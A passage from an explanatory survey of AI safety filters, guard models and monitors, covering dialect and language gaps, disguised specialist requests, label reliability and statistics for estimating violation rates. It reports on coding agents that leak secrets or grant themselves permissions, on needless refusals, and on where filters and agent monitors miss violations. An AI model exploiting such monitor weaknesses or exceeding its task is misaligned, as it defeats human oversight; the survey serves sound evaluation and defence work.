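Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard on about 16,000 local examples. Its miss rate fell to 6% and its false-alarm rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. A version trained on only about 1,100 examples missed even fewer unsafe prompts but raised more false alarms. The test probably overstates the new guard's accuracy, because it comes from the same collection as the training data and because automatic tools had already rated its safe examples as low in toxicity. The result still suggests that a modest amount of local data can correct a large regional gap.

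Guards that supervise agents are also sensitive to which language the user writes in. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) kept an agent's action the same and changed only the language of the user's request. As a control, it also reworded the request in English, and the rewording did not explain the effect of changing the language.

Dialect can mislead the reward model in best-of-n too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used software to translate 1,843 test items into African American Language, their term for the dialect. All 17 reward models became worse at choosing the reply that people preferred, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. A reward model gave a higher score to a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but to the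 reply that gave the PIN when it was in the dialect.

Some of the difference may come from the translation, which speakers of the dialect rated as only moderately natural in an earlier study. When Mire and colleagues scored pairs of texts that people had written or translated, 11 of the 17 models gave the dialect version the higher average score, although several differences were tiny. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that learned filters still flag text resembling African-American English disproportionately often.

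### Meaning spread over several turns

Suppose the bank's assistant gives the first four digits of an account number in one message and the last four in the next. Neither message contains eight digits, so both pass the check. Redrawing the second message may not help, because another draft with the same four digits would also pass. The bank needs to run the pattern over the assistant's recent messages together.

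Some harms depend on who is speaking as well as on what came before. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. It is a warning sign of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it may be about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. No filter can tell these cases apart from the message alone. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test with matched pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody has properly measured how often filters miss such cases.

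A context-aware filter, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, also reads the earlier conversation, which exposes more private conversation to analysis. It needs training examples in which the context changes the correct label, because a filter trained only on single messages may ignore the rest of the conversation even when it has access to it.

### Topics missing from the training labels

In finance, a haircut is the amount a lender subtracts from an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide a haircut may want to mislead investors, but a filter without financial training could classify the request as a question about hairdressing. Choi and colleagues, several of whom work at the South Korean bank KakaoBank, built a test of 2,275 prompts and replies containing financial, medical and legal terms.

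F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On specialist prompts, three widely used moderation tools, including OpenAI's, had F1 scores of 0.5% or less, so they caught almost nothing. ShieldGemma scored 17.3%, compared with an average of 68.4% on public safety tests. But WildGuard, a general guard, scored 84.4% on the specialist prompts and 84.2% on the public tests, so broad training can cover some subjects that the guard's designers did not single out.

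ExpGuard, the team's own guard, scored 93.3% on the specialist prompts, but 85.3% when trained without the specialist examples. On replies, which matter more for an output filter, removing those examples lowered the score only from 92.7% to 92.0%, so something else in the training must explain most of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard on replies. The same process produced the training and test examples, with GPT-4o writing prompts around technical terms, so real customers' questions may be harder.

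In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same type of guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The F1 scores for unsafe prompts, given in the table, show more clearly what changes when the training labels come from a different source.

| Test set | Trained on AEGIS 2.0 | Trained on WildGuardMix | Trained on ToxicChat |
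|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2% | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| WildGuardMix | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.4% |
| ToxicChat | 71.8% | 68.0% | 82.3% |

On each test, the guards trained on other data scored 5 to 16 points lower than the one trained on matching data. Part of this gap may arise because the datasets define "unsafe" differently, in which case the guard is correctly applying the definition it was trained on.

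Their guard, ARBITER, is designed to handle ambiguous prompts better. It writes the strongest case that a prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, then compares the two before giving a verdict. It generally did better on unfamiliar data than earlier guards trained on the same datasets. However, the reasoning often made verdicts worse until the researchers changed the training to put more weight on the final label. Even then, a version that gave its verdict without reasoning did better on ToxicChat when both were trained on WildGuardMix.

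Training on adversarial data is another way to fill gaps. Choi and colleagues retrained their guard with 270 disguised specialist requests, and it then detected more disguised requests than any other guard in the comparison. But retraining on known weaknesses does not show that none remain. Sustained testing still revealed failures in the improved versions of both Redwood's injury filter and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

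### Leaving the decision to a person

When a filter is unsure, the system can abstain, which in a chat usually means sending the fallback reply. A person can review the case later, and Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. Qwen3Guard supports this with a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, but Chu and colleagues point out that the operator still has to decide how to handle cases with that label.

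The group of flagged inputs can also be large. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small version of Qwen3Guard labelled 78% to 85% of the harmless statements that resemble hate speech as controversial or unsafe in ten of the eleven languages. Anyone reviewing every flagged case would have to read most of these harmless statements. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer of them, so the load on a real service would be lighter.

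Reviewing only the cases where a filter is uncertain misses violations that it scores as safe with high confidence. The word list that matched nothing in Latin-script Hindi, for example, would not have sent any of that text for review. Where tests have shown a filter to be weak in a language or subject, an operator can choose cases for review by language or subject instead of by score. Reviewers should also read some of the replies that passed, since a filter that works poorly in a language will flag few replies in it, however many are harmful.

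## Measuring reliability against human labels

Measuring a filter's reliability involves writing a definition, sampling, labelling, and calculating an estimate with an interval around it. A mistake at any step can distort the result more than the filter's own errors do.

### From a definition to an interval

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers in which researchers tried to provoke harmful output from language models. Twenty-three of the papers did not define harm, and only five developed their own definition. For the team's own test, the first author labelled 520 replies as a pilot, used that experience to write a definition, and finalised it before labelling the real set. A reply to a request about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. A fake news story counted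 only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke did not count.

Once it has a definition, the bank has to choose which drafts people will read. Suppose its filter has accepted 86,000 of 100,000 drafts and blocked the other 14,000. If people read only the blocked drafts, they would learn how many were false alarms but not how many violations the filter missed. Reading only the accepted drafts would let them estimate the residual violation rate, but they could not tell whether the filter had lowered it or the generator rarely broke the rule anyway.

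People label 1,000 random drafts from each group and find 6 violations among the accepted drafts and 320 among the blocked ones. Each labelled draft represents 86 drafts in the accepted group or 14 in the blocked group, so the filter missed about 516 violations and caught about 4,480, a miss rate of 10.3%. Pooling the two samples without these weights would understate the miss rate as 1.8% (6 of 326). The weighted estimate is still uncertain because it depends on only 6 missed violations. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 2 to 13, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 20%. Any further labelling should go mainly to accepted drafts.

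*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used the same kind of weighting. Random samples of filtered text contained very few texts with high toxicity scores, so the researchers picked extra high-scoring texts for people to judge and weighted the labels to compensate. A system that redraws rejected outputs also needs Redwood's correction for each prompt's acceptance rate.

Annotators should not know what the filter decided. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, annotators did not see the model's name, the defence in use, or the automatic judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls people's answers towards it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

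The test also needs outputs that nobody used to tune the filter. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality on 15 directories until it matched the reference score exactly 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Most of those reference scores came from a model calibrated to human scores. Errors can also enter labels after people assign them. In one of Wahi's systems, a program that imported reviewers' decisions recorded a contract clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. An automatic optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from an agent's instructions because they conflicted with the false labels.

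The bank cannot use its own filter to grade the replies it releases. Every released reply scored below the filter's threshold, so the filter would find no violations, however many it had missed. A separate judge with similar training is likely to miss some of the same violations. Suppose 50 violations have got past the filter. A judge that catches 90% of violations in unfiltered drafts might catch only 40% of these, or 20. Correcting for a 90% detection rate would raise the estimate only to about 22. The bank therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on drafts that passed the filter.

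A model that grades its own writing raises a similar worry. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one of the three models under test, acting as judge, found three of the seven replies that broke a policy. A larger, separate judge found six when its prompt described the expected behaviour, but only three when it did not. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of self-grading because there were only seven cases and the judges differed in size.

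### Agreement beyond chance

Before comparing a filter with people, researchers check how far people agree with one another. Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 outputs.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| A passes | 25 | 930 | 955 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 outputs, or 95%. But each rater passes 95.5% of outputs, so they would agree often even if they labelled at random. The chance that both flag an output is 0.045², and the chance that both pass it is 0.955², which makes 91.4% in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieve:

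kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.950 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure here reflects real disagreement, since both raters flagged only 20 of the 70 outputs that either of them flagged. The violation rate therefore depends heavily on the rule for settling disagreements, and a published rate means little without that rule. The rate is 2% if both raters must flag an output, 7% if one is enough, and somewhere in between if a third person casts the deciding vote.

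Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks on their chatbots, using the same 0 to 4 scale as the attackers. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when the attackers' ratings were also excluded. Some of the first increase probably comes from the statistic, which in its usual form treats ratings of 0 and 1 as the same amount of disagreement as 0 and 4.

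Rarity does not explain these low values. Across the study, attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. At that rate, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time, far less than the 95% in the example above.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can count near misses as partial agreement. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, at least three people judged each text, and the researchers coded "not toxic" as 0, "not sure" as 0.5 and both levels of "toxic" as 1. Alpha was 0.49 for the unfiltered model's texts and 0.48 for all the models together. These values are similar to the kappa for attack success, but the two tasks had different scales and base rates, so the similarity is not evidence that they were equally hard.

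### Who disagrees, and why

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They used 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people. Asking the raters to explain themselves would have been expensive and perhaps unreliable, so the researchers fitted a short set of if-then rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

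Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix this. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but this was not written in the policy, and the organisation that wrote it would have to decide whether they count as safe.

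Some differences between raters seemed to follow their backgrounds. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which raters with a college education marked as unsafe and those with less education did not. These are single examples, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that identity causes such judgements. They also found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority passed, so a filter trained on majority votes would learn to pass those conversations too.

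Toxicity ratings also depend on whether raters belong to the group that a text is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people inside and outside the targeted group gave significantly different ratings, and they disagreed most over text about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that group members recognised, and sometimes saw harm where members saw none. Hiring more outsiders would therefore make the estimate more precise but would not correct these errors.

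Vague categories may leave more room for such differences. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), Americans labelled social media posts about elections. Their political ideology was clearly associated with how often they chose the label "speculation" (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but only weakly with how often they chose "conspiracy" (0.06). The wording of the question also matters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated generated images as less harmful to themselves than to others, and the size of that gap differed between men and women. If raters are asked only whether an output is "harmful", each has to decide whose harm to consider.

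Language models used in place of human labelers also disagree with one another. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label a public safety dataset, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items.

### When failures are rare

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that human readers find no violations in n released replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. So if they find no violations in 3,000 replies, the rate is probably below 0.1%, and getting the limit down to 0.01% takes 30,000 replies with no violations. The limit rises to 4.7/n if they find one violation and 6.3/n if they find two. Redwood's first injury filter missed two injuries among about 73,000 accepted continuations, which gives an upper limit of about 0.009%, somewhat higher than the 0.0070% that the team got from bootstrapping.

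The rule assumes the replies are independent. If the 3,000 replies came from only 30 prompts, a type of prompt that makes up 5% of the bank's traffic would have a 21% chance of not appearing in the test.

Labelling errors also limit how low a violation rate can be measured, and a larger sample does not remove this limit. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of clean outputs as violations. In 10,000 replies with no violations, they would report about 50. With five real violations, they would report about 55, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. To measure a true rate of 0.05%, the bank would have to know the labellers' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

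A second reading of every flagged reply reduces false flags. If the two readers' mistakes are independent, the chance that both wrongly flag a clean reply is 0.0025%. The gain will be smaller in practice, because borderline wording tends to mislead both readers. Requiring both readers to agree also misses some real violations. If each reader independently recognises 90% of them, both will recognise only 81%.

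### The same detector at different base rates

As with the toxicity classifier, a smaller share of a detector's alarms are correct when violations are rarer. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to catch coding agents that go beyond their task, for example by sending secrets to an outside address or giving themselves extra permissions. One detector matched each step against 847 patterns. Another used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each step in context. The researchers measured both on 216 recorded runs, half of which contained a violation, and projected the results to a collection in which 8.1% did. The last two rows of the table apply the same error rates to other violation rates.

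| | Pattern guard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Clean runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Alerts per 1,000 runs, 81 of them bad | 785 | 129 |
| Alerts that are right, if 8.1% of runs are bad | 9% | 60% |
| Alerts that are right, if 50% of runs are bad | 53% | 94% |
| Alerts that are right, if 0.1% of runs are bad | 0.1% | 1.7% |

A balanced test therefore makes both detectors look far better than they would in ordinary use. At a base rate of 0.1%, even the model judge would produce about 59 alerts for a reviewer to check for each real violation.

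The 60% figure is uncertain. The judge flagged about six of the 108 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the share of correct alerts between 77% and 42%. The clean runs in the test were paired with the bad ones, with the same task but no violation. Most runs in the larger collection had no such pair, and the judge might raise fewer false alarms on them. Language models wrote all the runs, so real agents may behave differently.

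Another weakness of the pattern guard, its poor timing, does not show up in labels for whole runs. Four annotators with security backgrounds marked the step at which each bad run went wrong. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.82), perhaps because a forbidden action is easier to recognise than an offensive remark. In the bad runs that the guard flagged, only 23% of first alerts came at the violation or within three steps after it, about what random timing would give. Most came earlier, while the agent was still behaving properly. The guard's 86.1% recall therefore includes many runs that it flagged for the wrong reason.

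### String matching, model judges and people

Wan and colleagues tested eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had given to harmful requests under an automated attack. The first author labelled every reply without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and counted 48 as harmful. The table lists six of the eight evaluators.

| Evaluator | Replies flagged | Misses, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Kappa |
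|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching: no refusal phrase found | 68 | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating harm from 1 to 5, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

An evaluator can get the total number of harmful replies right while mislabeling individual replies. GPT-4o without criteria flagged 48 replies, matching the human total, but it missed a third of the harmful ones and flagged an equal number of harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human label on 92% of replies, yet 45 of its 58 flags were wrong. It processed each reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also had no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses.

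Such errors can change a study's conclusion. The human labels showed little difference between the two models, with harmful replies to 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look twice as vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look less than half as vulnerable, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The cutoff for harm also affects the results. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, counting only the top score as harmful reduced the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. These comparisons all rest on 48 cases labeled by one person, who could not always check whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

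String matching did reasonably well here because almost every reply was either a refusal in stock phrases or a real attempt to comply. It works less well when a model refuses in unusual words. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a keyword matcher missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model's training. It missed the most for the versions with the lowest reported refusal rates, so part of the reported difference between versions came from the matcher. The researchers also checked Llama Guard 3 by hand. Of 56 replies it had labeled unsafe, 39 were harmful answers to the request, and most of the others were refusals or off topic.

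According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), model judges are good at recognising refusals, but they overrate the harm of replies that promise help without giving it, such as an offer of a step-by-step guide with no guide attached. One judge was explicitly instructed that such replies were harmless, but it still gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1.

Agreement also falls on partial answers. Two researchers labelled 240 replies for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) and discussed every disagreement, but they still classed 108 replies as ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched their verdict 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). The sample included extra cases on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary replies.

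A kappa from one study does not carry over to a setting with a different violation rate. In *SARSteer*, a model judge and human annotators agreed on 90.8% of 500 replies, with a kappa of 0.81. The judge missed three of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. With the same error rates but only 1% of replies unsafe, kappa would drop to 0.11, and the judge would flag 14.5% of replies. The researchers reasonably describe the judge's figures as upper limits on the true rate, but at low rates those limits would be too loose to be much use.

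A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still miss every case of the rarer class. The self-grading judge in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* agreed with the human labels for safety risk 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14, but detected none of the 11 risky cases. A program that always answered "no risk" would have agreed 80% of the time.

### Correcting a judge's count

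If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its total without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged share combines correct flags with false alarms, and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 3% of the bank's released replies, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The corrected violation rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. A batch of 10,000 replies would then contain about 114 violations, of which the judge flags about 102. It also wrongly flags about 198 of the 9,886 acceptable replies, so about two-thirds of its 300 flags are false alarms.

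People have to label examples to measure those error rates, and this adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the bank measured sensitivity on 100 violations and specificity on 500 acceptable replies, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0% to about 2.4%. With 5,000 acceptable replies, it would run from 0.6% to 1.7%.

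At such low rates, the judge may not be worth using in this way. If people labelled 5,100 randomly chosen replies and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 0.9% to 1.4%. The correction does worse because the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, which is more than the rate the bank wants to measure. Lee and colleagues likewise find that their method beats human labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate.

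The bank would do better to use the judge's flags to choose which replies people label. Reviewers could label all 300 flagged replies and a random 1,000 of the 9,700 others. If they found 102 violations among the flagged replies and one in the sample of others, those 1,300 labels would give an estimate of (102 + 9.7)/10,000, or 1.1%, with an interval of about 1.0% to 1.6%.

The correction fails when it rests on very few labels. One dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples for measuring specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. When a judge misses most violations, a result of zero gives almost no information about the true rate. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored agents that handle customers' transactions, had a recall of about 20% and reported no defects in one test.

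*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. The correction formula stays valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but they may also depend on which model wrote it. The formula divides by J, a measure of judge quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the two models. When one judge graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's, and one corrected comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. The bank would face the same risk if it changed its generator and kept the old error rates.

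The main alternative is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, and the judge's verdicts on the full set serve to adjust the result:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

If people find violations in 1.2% of the sample, and the judge flags 3.1% of the sample and 3.0% of all replies, then λ = 1 gives 1.1%. A smaller λ relies less on the judge, and λ = 0 ignores it. In Fiedler's simulations, a version that chose λ from the data held up better with weak judges than the other correction did. However, it needs fresh labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the replies under test. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a safety test of the approach, but experts had marked about 52.5% of the conversations as risky, so the test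 gives little evidence of how well the method works when violations are rare.

### Conformal calibration

In conformal calibration, an operator uses labelled cases to choose a filter threshold that comes with a guarantee, instead of measuring the filter after choosing a threshold. Suppose the bank has 999 labelled drafts and wants at most a 1% chance that the next draft is a violation and passes the filter. It chooses the most lenient threshold at which no more than nine of the 999 drafts are violations that pass.

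The limit is nine because the calculation treats the next draft as the thousandth and assumes the worst about it. If that draft also fails, there are ten failures among 1,000 drafts. Any of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new draft is a failure is at most 10/1,000. In general, k failures among n labelled cases meet a target α if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 labelled drafts and a 1% target, the bank could allow no failures, and with fewer than 99 it could not meet the target. Labelling errors also count against the limit. If labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of clean drafts as violations, and the filter passes most clean drafts, those errors could use up four or five of the nine allowed failures.

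The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of drafts that the bank might have labelled, and a particular set may contain unusually few failures by chance. For a threshold fixed in advance, nine failures in 999 drafts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the bank could allow only four failures. The 1% target is also a share of all drafts, including those the filter blocks, so if half the drafts pass, up to 2% of the released ones could be violations.

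Redrawing also complicates the argument, which requires that a more lenient threshold never remove a failure. This is true with one draft per prompt, but not always with redrawing. Under a stricter threshold, the filter might reject a good first draft that it would have released under a lenient one, then accept a violation on the next try.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, avoid this requirement by testing each setting of the whole system separately. Their system checks a reply one claim at a time. When a guard model considers a claim unsafe, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and writes a new one. They run a given setting on N calibration prompts and calculate the average risk score, r. With probability 1 − δ, the true average is no higher than the value b, above r, at which

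r · ln(r/b) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

They also calculate a second bound and use the lower of the two. If r is zero and δ is 5%, the equation gives almost exactly the 3/N limit for a run with no failures. If r is 5% on 500 prompts, the bound is at most 7.8%. To approve several settings at once, they divide δ among them, which keeps the chance of wrongly approving any of them below δ.

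C-SafeGen certifies risk as measured by its guard model, which assigns each reply a probability of being unsafe. The same guard also selects which claims to rewrite. If it scores a whole type of violation near zero, those replies will pass and count as safe in the certificate. The mathematics works for any score between zero and one, so the bank could use human labels instead of the guard's scores to get a bound on violations as people judge them.

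In tests on two sets of harmful requests, every setting the method approved for a 10% risk target stayed below that target. This confirms that the bound holds for the guard's scores, though 10% is far above the rates a commercial service would want. Kang and colleagues also state that their system produces the same distribution of replies as ordinary rejection sampling if nothing later in a reply can redeem an unsafe claim, but this is not true in general. If the system treats "You could buy" as a finished claim and rewrites only what follows, it will produce too many replies with that opening, just as blocking fund names token by token did. The risk bound does not depend on this statement, because it comes from measuring the system's actual output.

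Both guarantees assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts and are interchangeable with them. Suppose 1% of the bank's calibration prompts were like the earlier hard prompt, on which 55% of released replies are violations after enough redraws, and the rest were ordinary. The overall violation rate would be about 0.6%, within a 1% target. If hard prompts later made up 5% of traffic, the rate would rise to 2.8% with the same filter and threshold. Labelling a new sample would restore the guarantee for the new mix of prompts, but people trying to get past the filter could change the mix again as soon as the bank had finished.

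## Using the filters in training

Filtering replies at release uses extra computing on every reply for as long as the service runs. If half of a generator's drafts pass, redrawing takes two drafts per reply on average, and best-of-16 always takes sixteen. Training the generator to write acceptable replies takes a lot of computing, but only once. Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 95%. The average with redrawing falls from 2 drafts per reply to about 1.05, so if the training used as much computing as a million drafts, the savings would equal that amount after about 1.06 million replies.

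Xu and colleagues had other reasons for moving the filter into the model. A company that releases a chatbot for download has to release the classifier with it, users need enough computing power to run both, and anyone who wants unsafe output can leave the classifier out. Behavior learned in training is harder to remove, although later fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

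The simplest method uses the filter to build a training set:

1. Collect prompts, including some that tend to produce violations.
2. Draw one or more replies to each prompt from the generator.
3. Run the filter and discard the replies that it rejects.
4. Adjust the generator's parameters to lower the average of −ln p(y | x) over the remaining pairs of prompt x and reply y, which makes those replies more probable.

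For each prompt, the generator learns the distribution that redrawing produces. If it learned this perfectly, it would write on the first try what it used to write only after several rejections. It would also learn the filter's mistakes. On the earlier hard prompt, 55% of the drafts that pass are violations, so more than half of the training examples for that prompt would be violations.

Filtering also tends to leave the training set short of the prompts that matter most, those the model usually fails. If the model writes one reply per prompt, a prompt with an 86% pass rate usually supplies an example, and one with a 10% pass rate rarely does. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tested a stricter recipe that generates five replies and keeps a prompt only if all five pass. It would keep the first prompt 47% of the time and the second about once in 100,000 tries. After Qwen3-8B,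 an open model from Alibaba, was trained this way, its average failure rate on four tests, three for harmful answers and one for needless refusals, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

### The "baked-in" chatbot

In 2020, Xu and colleagues replaced bad training examples instead of discarding them. A chatbot that never sees offensive messages in training has no examples of how to respond to them well. When trained without such messages, their chatbot often copied what the user had said. They therefore ran a classifier over human conversations from the training data. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with an invitation to change the subject, for instance to paddleboarding. They called the result "baked-in" safety because the finished chatbot needed no classifier.

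With a higher proportion of altered to ordinary examples in training, the chatbot changed the subject more often and a classifier flagged fewer of its replies as offensive. With few altered examples, it changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations, and the classifier flagged 7.5% of the replies. With many, it changed the subject in 66.1% of replies, and the classifier flagged 0.9%. Even then, it changed the subject in only 0.2% of replies to a set of friendly conversations, so it had learned roughly when to do it.

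The test with human judges used the same 180 provocative conversations as the test of the run-time filters.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filter | 55.0% |
| Baked in, model trained from scratch | 68.3% |
| Baked in, by fine-tuning the existing model | 75.6% |
| Same classifier kept as a run-time filter | 87.2% |

Fine-tuning therefore achieved just under two-thirds of the filter's improvement. With a second classifier, trained partly on machine-made labels, the gap was smaller (78.3% against 83.9%), though a test of 180 conversations is too small to measure such differences precisely. In ordinary chats, the fine-tuned model never changed the subject without cause, while the run-time filter did so in 2.6% of replies. Xu and colleagues called matching the filter's results an important next step.

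### Better examples to learn from

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models can often write a safe reply even when their most probable reply is unsafe. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, then tested it on harmful requests disguised in ways the training had not covered. For one kind of disguise, the model's most probable reply was unsafe for 50% of the requests, but when they sampled 64 replies to each request, all 64 were unsafe for only 20%. Training would therefore have to make the safe replies more probable.

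The researchers suspected that stock refusals teach a model to recognise the surface features of a request, so they created examples that also contain reasoning. They gave GPT-4o a harmful request and guidelines on how to think it through, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. One model then judged whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, a second judged whether the answer was a proper refusal, and the researchers kept only examples that passed both checks. They trained Llama on these examples with the guidelines removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to reason this way without being told to. The user sees the model's answer but not its reasoning.

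After ordinary refusal training, attacks using four kinds of disguised request succeeded between 45.5% and 92% of the time. With the new examples, the rates were between 0% and 44%. The content of the guidelines mattered as well as the filtering. In a smaller experiment, examples with reasoning alone reduced the attacker's success rate on one kind of disguise only from 31.5% to 30%. The rate dropped to 4.5% when the guidelines also required the model to score the safety of each step and revise its answer based on the scores. A Llama 3 model trained with the method answered 92% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, compared with 95% for the model it started from.

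Lee, Park and colleagues developed ThinkSafe, a method in which the model writes its own training examples. It is for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often become less safe as they learn to solve harder problems. To each harmful prompt, they added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. They sampled one response, discarded it if Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe, and trained the model on the remaining responses without the added instruction. For harmless prompts, they filtered the model's normal responses. The filter removed few responses, except with the smallest DeepSeek model.

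| Model | Discarded, harmful prompts | Discarded, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 4.84% | 1.07% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 12.86% | 11.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 0.48% | 0.81% |

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the added instruction, which made safe responses common enough to collect. Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 35.1% of the requests in HarmBench before training and to 9.1% afterwards. Its needless refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, and its average score on maths and science problems rose slightly. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and graded the HarmBench responses, which could have biased the result in the method's favour, but filtering with WildGuard instead gave almost the same result.

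Training a model on its own writing seems to protect its other abilities, because the examples are already close to what it would produce. Training Qwen3-1.7B instead on examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its average score on reasoning problems by 22.6 percentage points. ThinkSafe is also fast. For the smallest Qwen3 model, sampling and training took about three hours, compared with 21 for a version of reinforcement learning that gave slightly better reasoning but worse safety.

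### Rewards built from rules

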